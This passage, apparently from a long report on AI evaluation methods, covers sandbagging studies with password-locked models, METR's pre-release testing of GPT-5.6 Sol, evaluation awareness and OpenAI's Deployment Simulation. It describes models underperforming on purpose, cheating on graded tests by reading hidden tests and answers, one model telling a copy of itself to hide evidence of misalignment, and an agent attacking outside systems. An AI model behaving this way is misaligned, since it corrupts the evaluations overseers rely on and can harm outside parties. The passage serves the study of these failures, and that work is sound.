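The 3/n bound also applies only to the elicitation method that produced the failures. It allows for bad luck, but not for the possibility that another method would work better. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo never fully exploited any of the test's buffer overflows. Thousands more failures with that prompt would have pushed the bound close to zero, yet with Naptime the same model exploited every overflow within ten tries.

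### Models that hide an ability

These methods mostly assume that the model is trying to do well. To learn whether evaluators can overcome sandbagging, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models that performed at full strength when the prompt contained a password and much worse otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, on tasks including coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

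Training on a few good demonstrations usually worked. When answers were long, as in coding, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts a grader marks correct. This often worked but was less reliable. In mathematics, it did worse when the model's visible answers were so poor that there was rarely a correct one to reward.

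*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, more adversarial experiment by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak on a single hacking test, while Baobab, Maple and Yew did not sandbag. The red team also gave some of the models odd but innocent habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-answer.

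In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, vary the prompts and examine internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 and could train the models. It gave its confidence that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's confidence, without training | Blue team's confidence, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
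| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only one model correctly in the first phase, and its report recommended deploying only Cedar. Even its correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck, because the test it suspected most was one where Oak wasn't sandbagging. The high figures for the harmless models may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team needed at least 90% confidence in every sandbagging model to win.

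The false alarms had several causes. Harmless models often improved as much with a new prompt as sandbagging ones did, so improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging. Yew was a small public model that the red team had padded to look larger, and the blue team read its ordinary mistakes as signs of concealment. The most promising tools were probes, which search a model's internal activity for patterns associated with deception. They singled out Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives also set them off, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

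Training on one correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores sharply on many tests, which revealed its hidden ability. The blue team still got only two models right in the second phase, because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so a gain from training doesn't measure how much ability was hidden. The same kind of training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, though Baobab had no hidden ability.

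Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models on the tasks being tested, whether or not the models seem to be sandbagging. This is sound advice for measuring ability, because evaluators who get a model's full performance don't need to know why it was lower before. Detecting sandbagging still matters, because a developer that learned its model was deliberately hiding one ability would have reason to doubt the model's other test results.

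The experiment was small, with one blue team and two sandbagging models built from the same original model. Researchers had also trained those models to underperform, so their visible reasoning contained no plan to sandbag. A model that decided to sandbag on its own might reveal its plan in that reasoning. It might also adapt to the evaluators' methods, for example by performing well whenever it detected that it was being trained.

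### Abilities that people cannot demonstrate

Oak's case shows that training can fail to recover a hidden ability when evaluators have no examples of the task that matters. Training Oak on demonstrations from other tests did not raise its hacking score. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training models in one subject could recover hidden ability in others, but their models were underperforming in the training subject too, so the training directly penalised the underperformance. Oak wasn't sandbagging on the other tests, so there was no underperformance for the training to correct. Greenblatt and colleagues also recovered little when they trained on a subject that the password didn't affect.

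Demonstrations have to be good as well as relevant. Training on demonstrations makes a model more likely to imitate them, so a model whose hidden ability exceeds its teacher's will perform below that ability if it copies the teacher well. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with demonstrations from a weaker model. The trained models did better than the teacher but often fell far below their hidden ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. They pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those results were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If no person or model has ever done a task, there are no demonstrations to train on.

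People can partly compensate by working slowly. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a person could spend a week constructing an example of something a model does in five minutes. But models may also have strengths that people can't match even with extra time, such as recognising the owner of an anonymous account from its writing style. Models' best methods may also differ from human ones. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training the agents to copy the experts might make the agents worse.

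Reinforcement learning can get past this limit when success is easy to recognise. A computer can detect that a program has crashed even if nobody knows how to crash it, so hacking is a relatively favourable case. There is no such check for whether a research direction is a good one, and human graders may not recognise an answer that is better than any they could produce.

A model could also resist this kind of training by never attempting the strategies that work, leaving no successes to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does, but this only works for strategies people have thought of.

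### When a failed search limits the risk

On Redwood Research's account, a developer has to replace each untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous in a specified deployment. If the stand-in can't cause serious harm there, the developer can infer that the real adversary can't either. The developer therefore doesn't have to find everything a model could ever do.

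To assess misuse risk, the developer compares its testers with the likely attackers, much as Barnett and Thiergart proposed. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and both groups can read the same published research. Meta's procedure fell well short of this standard. It represented an attacker who pastes in some code and accepts the first reply, so it put no upper limit on what attackers who could build a scaffold might achieve.

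Redwood Research adds that the comparison holds only while the model, its tools and the known elicitation methods stay fixed. No team can anticipate all the improvements that others might make to those methods over several years. A developer that still has sole control of the weights should therefore test again as methods advance, and restrict the model if the new results are worse.

Headcounts don't help when the adversary is the model itself. The developer can instead argue that the model probably isn't sandbagging, for instance because it can't work out how to, or because its scores follow the trend of earlier models and fall as tasks get harder. Redwood Research found this plausible for the models it was writing about because it thought they could barely reason about deception. The argument is weaker now that OpenAI has reported that Astra can sandbag undetected when testers push it to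 evade monitoring. Cedar's scores also looked unsuspicious, which shows that an ordinary pattern of strengths and weaknesses can hide a lot of capability.

Alternatively, the developer can argue that training would have removed any sandbagging. This takes three premises:

1. A model that sandbags on the test would also sandbag on the training tasks.
2. The demonstrations or grades are good enough for training to penalise sandbagging.
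3. Training removes the sandbagging it penalises.

The first premise failed when the blue team trained Oak on other tests. The second fails for abilities that people can neither demonstrate nor grade. Experiments with locked models support the third, but only for models deliberately made to underperform. These experiments also can't show that training would recover an ability beyond any that researchers have already observed, because researchers need to know the hidden ability to check the result.

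### What published studies test

Frontier developers test their own latest models, but academic studies usually lag behind in both models and methods. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI.

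The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. Most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. So the lag is real, but its size depends considerably on the assumed test date.

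A paper on an older model can be accurate about that model but mislead readers who apply its results to current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts contain conclusions about AI in general, which encourages readers to do this.

The papers also leave out much of what a reader would need to judge the elicitation. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this on or off. Of the papers on such models that were available in full text, only 21% stated which setting they had used. Of the papers on models that could use tools, fewer than 6% stated whether the model had access to any.

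Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices could add up with a coding benchmark, on which nine successive downgrades reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. They had to estimate six of the nine steps from other comparisons, and several steps switch to a different model as well as a weaker set-up, so the example can't show how much of the fall is due to elicitation. Naptime is better evidence of elicitation's effect because the model stayed the same, but such comparisons require researchers to report exactly how they ran each test. Of the 3,052 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could check in full, 36 reported every applicable setting.

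## More access before release: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators usually have fewer ways than the developer to draw out a model's abilities. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. METR could test both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw visible reasoning. OpenAI also supplied instructions for its coding scaffold, answers to a risk questionnaire, and information on internal incidents.

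This access removed some common causes of an elicitation gap, such as refusals and an unsuitable scaffold, but it didn't include fine-tuning or the base model, both of which Barnett and Thiergart had recommended. The main obstacle, however, was that Sol cheated so often that METR could not produce a capability figure it trusted.

### The 50% time horizon

METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, a measure of a model's ability based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The model itself may need much less time, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

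METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* first measures how long tasks take people. Contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successes of four and nine hours give a length of six hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

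The model then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. METR fits a curve to the results that falls as the logarithm of task length rises. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The horizon is h, because when t equals h the chance is exactly one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

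The curve averages over tasks that vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors start each task with little background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project.

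### Three results for one model

Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests that METR used for grading. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

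| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The confidence intervals don't account for the choice of scoring rule. When cheating counts as failure, the interval's upper bound is 40 hours, well below both other estimates.

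Suppose that in six attempts at a 20-hour task, a model succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success and 67% if the evaluators discard those attempts. If the model cheats on all six attempts, the first two rates become 0% and 100%, and discarding leaves no result. METR lost several informative long tasks in this way. A suite has few such tasks, and they largely determine where a strong model's success curve crosses 50%, so scoring them differently could change the model's time horizon substantially.

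METR usually counts cheating as failure, which keeps Sol's score comparable with those of earlier models. The rule is easy to defend, because copying an answer does not show that a model can do the work. But the rule treats a model that cheated as if it would have failed had it followed the instructions. A model that could write the program might still take an easier route, and the rule would then understate its ability. When a company is deciding what safeguards to add, understating a model's ability is more dangerous than overstating it.

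There is also a case for counting cheating as success, since a criminal or a misaligned model has no reason to respect a test's rules, and finding an exploit can take skill. But counting it this way assumes that similar shortcuts exist outside the test. A company that needs a new program does not normally have a hidden copy of it on the same machine, so a model that relies on finding one would be much less useful to the company than its score suggests.

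Discarding attempts in which the model cheated avoids having to decide what they prove, but it assumes that the remaining attempts are representative. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts will come disproportionately from tasks it finds easy, and the estimated time horizon will be too long.

A success on a test normally gives a lower bound on ability, but only if the success is valid. The closest figure to a lower bound in Sol's results is five hours, the bottom of the first interval. Even that figure is reliable only if METR's reviewers caught the cheating, because METR counted any cheating its reviewers missed as real successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

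### METR's conclusion without a score

METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. On that basis, it judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

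The conclusion was reasonable but had weaker support than a successful test would have provided. One purpose of a pre-release test is to check whether a new model has departed from the trend, which can't be determined from the trend itself. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to approve METR's text.

METR focused on capability because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models. It also noted some overt bad tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

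METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this behaviour, because methods that could detect it would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the visible reasoning, since such training can teach a model to conceal its intentions. But METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

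This reasoning is sound, even though it makes bad behaviour seem reassuring and good behaviour seem worrying. A decline in detected misbehaviour could mean that a model is better aligned or that it is better at hiding its actions. METR thought that traditional testing before release could not determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR's grounds for reassurance are weaker than its grounds for worry, though, because a monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss a careful model. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, five of which could have fooled a user even on closer review. The agent didn't effectively disable monitors or erase the evidence in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a catalogue of known incidents can't include any that nobody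 noticed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also highlighted Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being in a test much less often than its predecessor. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have left more of its suspicions unstated.

### A shortage of long tasks

METR would have struggled to measure a model this capable even if the model had never cheated. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less. METR (2026) reported in February that even its expanded suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost everything in it. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate the time horizon, because the suite lacks tasks long enough to show where the model's success rate falls to one half.

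This had already happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added an early version of that model to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's reported horizon as at least 16 hours.

Horizons near the top of the range are also sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every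 version of the analysis, so the trend is more dependable than any one model's score. All of these effects are much smaller than the 24-fold difference that the treatment of cheating made for Sol.

A longer horizon can also be misleading about how much a model has improved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the systems than tasks that take two. Beyond that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of the time humans needed. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

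METR has since added much longer tasks, raising the ceiling on its measurements well above the 16 hours at which the older ones became unreliable. It published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

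The new suite also includes open-ended work that a computer can't easily grade. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR's researchers did not consider any of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If the models available in November could not do such work, Sol probably couldn't in June, which supports METR's view that Sol would not fully automate AI research. Better elicitation might change these results, though.

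### Would less cheating make scores trustworthy?

Developers could make tests easier to interpret by training models not to cheat. Models already differ in how often they cheat. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

These differences don't seem to come from ability alone. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own hacking tests. Every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not consistently do so more often. AISI concluded that how developers train a model has a substantial influence on cheating.

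OpenAI's results point the same way. It built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but it was measured on a single type of test, and Astra still sometimes exceeded its assignment in AISI's tests.

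A low enough cheating rate would largely solve the scoring problem METR had with Sol. A full time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, so a model that cheated in 1% of them would produce about ten doubtful results. Reviewers could examine each one, and the choice of scoring rule would change the overall success rate by no more than about one percentage point. But if all ten were attempts at the two or three longest tasks, they could change the estimated time horizon considerably. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model cheats on the tasks that determine its score. A rate from other scenarios is a poor substitute, especially because METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

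The rate will also be too low if reviewers miss cheating. AISI used another AI model to read through each run and label cheating, and it treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, since they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In a similar study, NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat but warned that its search could have missed some.

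AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and AISI knows of no successful cheating that they missed. It expects cheating to become harder to catch as models become more capable, and faster releases could leave evaluators less time to check. Fewer detected cheats will make scores more trustworthy only if evaluators' ability to detect cheating has kept pace with the models' capabilities.

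Cheating can also be dangerous in itself. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Real tasks with human reviewers

Evaluators could give a model a long real-world task and have people study what it does, instead of making automatically graded tests harder to cheat on. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) recommends this as a complement to benchmarks. An open-world evaluation typically uses one or a few tasks, lets people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and relies on a close reading of the model's logs instead of a single score.

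Tidy tests probably leave something out. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was graded automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, so it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong by that much.

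Kapoor and colleagues tested their approach by asking an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were interested less in the programming than in whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review process. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

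People had to step in five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions, and the agent caused only one, by losing track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submission cost only $25, and almost all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without prompting, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

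The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which a simple pass mark would have hidden. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing. A real-world outcome can therefore be as crude a measure as an automatic grade, and the method is more trustworthy mostly because people examine the work.

That examination takes a lot of time and money. Kapoor and colleagues note that the logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read even 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. Reviewers therefore have to use automated tools that, like AISI's monitor, may miss things. Running the tasks can also be expensive. A larger project, in which Claude agents built a C compiler (a program that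 translates code into machine instructions), cost about $20,000. At that price, six attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $12 million. The ten-day wait for Apple alone would also have used up most of the ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1.

With so few runs, chance can matter more than real differences between models, so the method can't rank them reliably. Repeating a test a year later may not help, because by then an agent with internet access might find a published solution. Human help makes it harder to decide how much credit the agent deserves. Kapoor and colleagues recommend practice runs, a record of every intervention, published logs and costs, and live monitoring for unexpected actions. These steps make the evidence easier to check, although a run may still be impossible to reproduce.

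Kapoor and colleagues say their method can reveal the "upper bound" of what agents achieve, meaning the best performance under favourable conditions. For a safety case, this is still a lower bound, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might achieve more, but it can be a very useful one. The app experiment showed that an agent could get through a real company's review process almost unaided, and the researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing so that it could prepare for a flood of automated submissions.

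The approach is hardest to apply to the most dangerous abilities. An evaluator can let an agent publish a harmless app, but can't let it attack a working hospital network as a test. Evaluators still depend on simulations for tasks like that, and a model may find a shortcut in a simulation that would not exist in a real attack.

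## More realistic tests: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

A model may behave well in an alignment evaluation because it recognises the test, and recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its visible reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. Good results from such models are hard to interpret, which is why METR said it might worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which relies partly on alignment tests, lists underestimated evaluation awareness among its limitations.

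The 96% figure counts every run in which the model raised the possibility, even if it then dismissed the idea. It doesn't show how often the model acted differently as a result.

### What recognising a test does to behaviour

The effect can go in either direction. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The model's belief that it was in a test therefore accompanied bad behaviour here, perhaps because the belief served as an excuse. The researchers recommend that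 evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in the same scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

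OpenAI has directly compared behaviour in tests and in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

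On this evidence, alignment tests can make a model look worse than it is, and evaluators can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by marking down every good result. But the original worry remains, because the finding describes average behaviour in six models, and a model that behaved well only while it thought someone was watching would look better in tests than it is.

Evaluators would like a model to behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its written principles. If a model had this property, its awareness of tests would do no harm. But to check for it, evaluators need at least one setting that the model believes is real.

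### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's approach is to build the test out of conversations that have already happened. It announced the method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The full account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

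1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rate as a forecast.
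5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The last step makes the result a prediction that can turn out wrong. The first step means evaluators don't have to imagine what might go wrong and write prompts for it, because the sample already contains whatever people ask about.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had all let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, 11 of which involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The others were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished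 a task or inventing the output of a tool.

One of these was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in these releases, and OpenAI had not caught it before release. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the audit in step three detected it. Williams and colleagues count this as limited evidence, since it is a single case of a fairly common behaviour.

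### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the releases studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast was therefore 15 or 6.7. OpenAI put the errors at the far end of the range at roughly ten times that size. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking show how much the accuracy varied (rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
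|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best in the first row, where it correctly predicted that a common form of dishonesty would triple. Its worst prediction, in the last row, was off by a factor of 21. OpenAI would have expected that behaviour to become less common, when in fact it became three times as common.

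Williams and colleagues made real predictions only for GPT-5.4. They preregistered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team couldn't have fitted the second set to the results, but OpenAI didn't have it when deciding whether to release the model. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either of the two simpler methods the team used for comparison.

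One of those simpler methods assumed that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model. The final forecasts were more accurate than this in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. The other method extrapolated from an existing OpenAI test made of prompts that had drawn bad behaviour from earlier models. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories where the team could compare them, which is only a borderline result. It had done better in eight before the team, after seeing the outcomes, corrected an error that had made the older test's estimates look worse.

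This record is less discouraging than it sounds. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and when rates barely change, the earlier model's rate is a hard prediction to beat. Developers most need warning of a change. Among harmful-content categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases over three releases, compared with seven for the existing test. But nobody knows before release which rates will move. A developer who saw the forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking could not have known that the old figure was the better predictor.

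The researchers also looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from GPT-5.4's real record had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up turned out to cause most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replies and the software that serves real users, and OpenAI has since fixed that mismatch. If the team is right, later forecasts should have far fewer extreme misses, and outsiders can check this if OpenAI keeps publishing them.

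### Whether the model could tell

The researchers tested whether replayed conversations look real by showing transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asking it whether each came from real use or a test. They also had monitors search the visible reasoning in those transcripts for statements that the model was in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

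| Source of the transcript | Labelled a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

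This is the strongest result in the study because the differences are so large, but it comes from an easy case. GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. A more perceptive model might also find signs that GPT-5.2 missed, so OpenAI would need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

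### Agents and simulated tools

Chat is relatively easy to replay because the model only has to produce text. An agent also runs commands, edits files and sends requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The developer can rarely rebuild the systems the agent used exactly as they were. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

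Williams and colleagues got around this by having a second model simulate the tools, writing what each command would have returned. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. The simulating model could consult the original session, so that a repeated command got the same result as before. It also had a database of past commands and their results, read-only access to network services, and a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run some commands.

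GPT-5.4 then acted as judge, comparing a real continuation with a simulated one and picking which was real. It was wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. GPT-5.5 scored as more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, which is useful for a developer to know before staff start using a model.

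The simulation is least reliable when the new model does something the old one didn't. As the new model's actions diverge from the original session, the record of that session helps less, and the model simulating the tools has to make up more of their responses. A much more capable agent is also the most likely to diverge.

### Rare failures and new abilities

Suppose that a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, and that the developer replays one million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

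1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the developer has about nine chances in ten of finding nothing. A 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30 million conversations. Meanwhile, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

Seeing the failure once may not be enough either. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a single real failure will appear among about 100 false alarms. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it turned up at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. That limit is far above the one-in-a-billion failure rates usual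 for systems that could cause severe harm.

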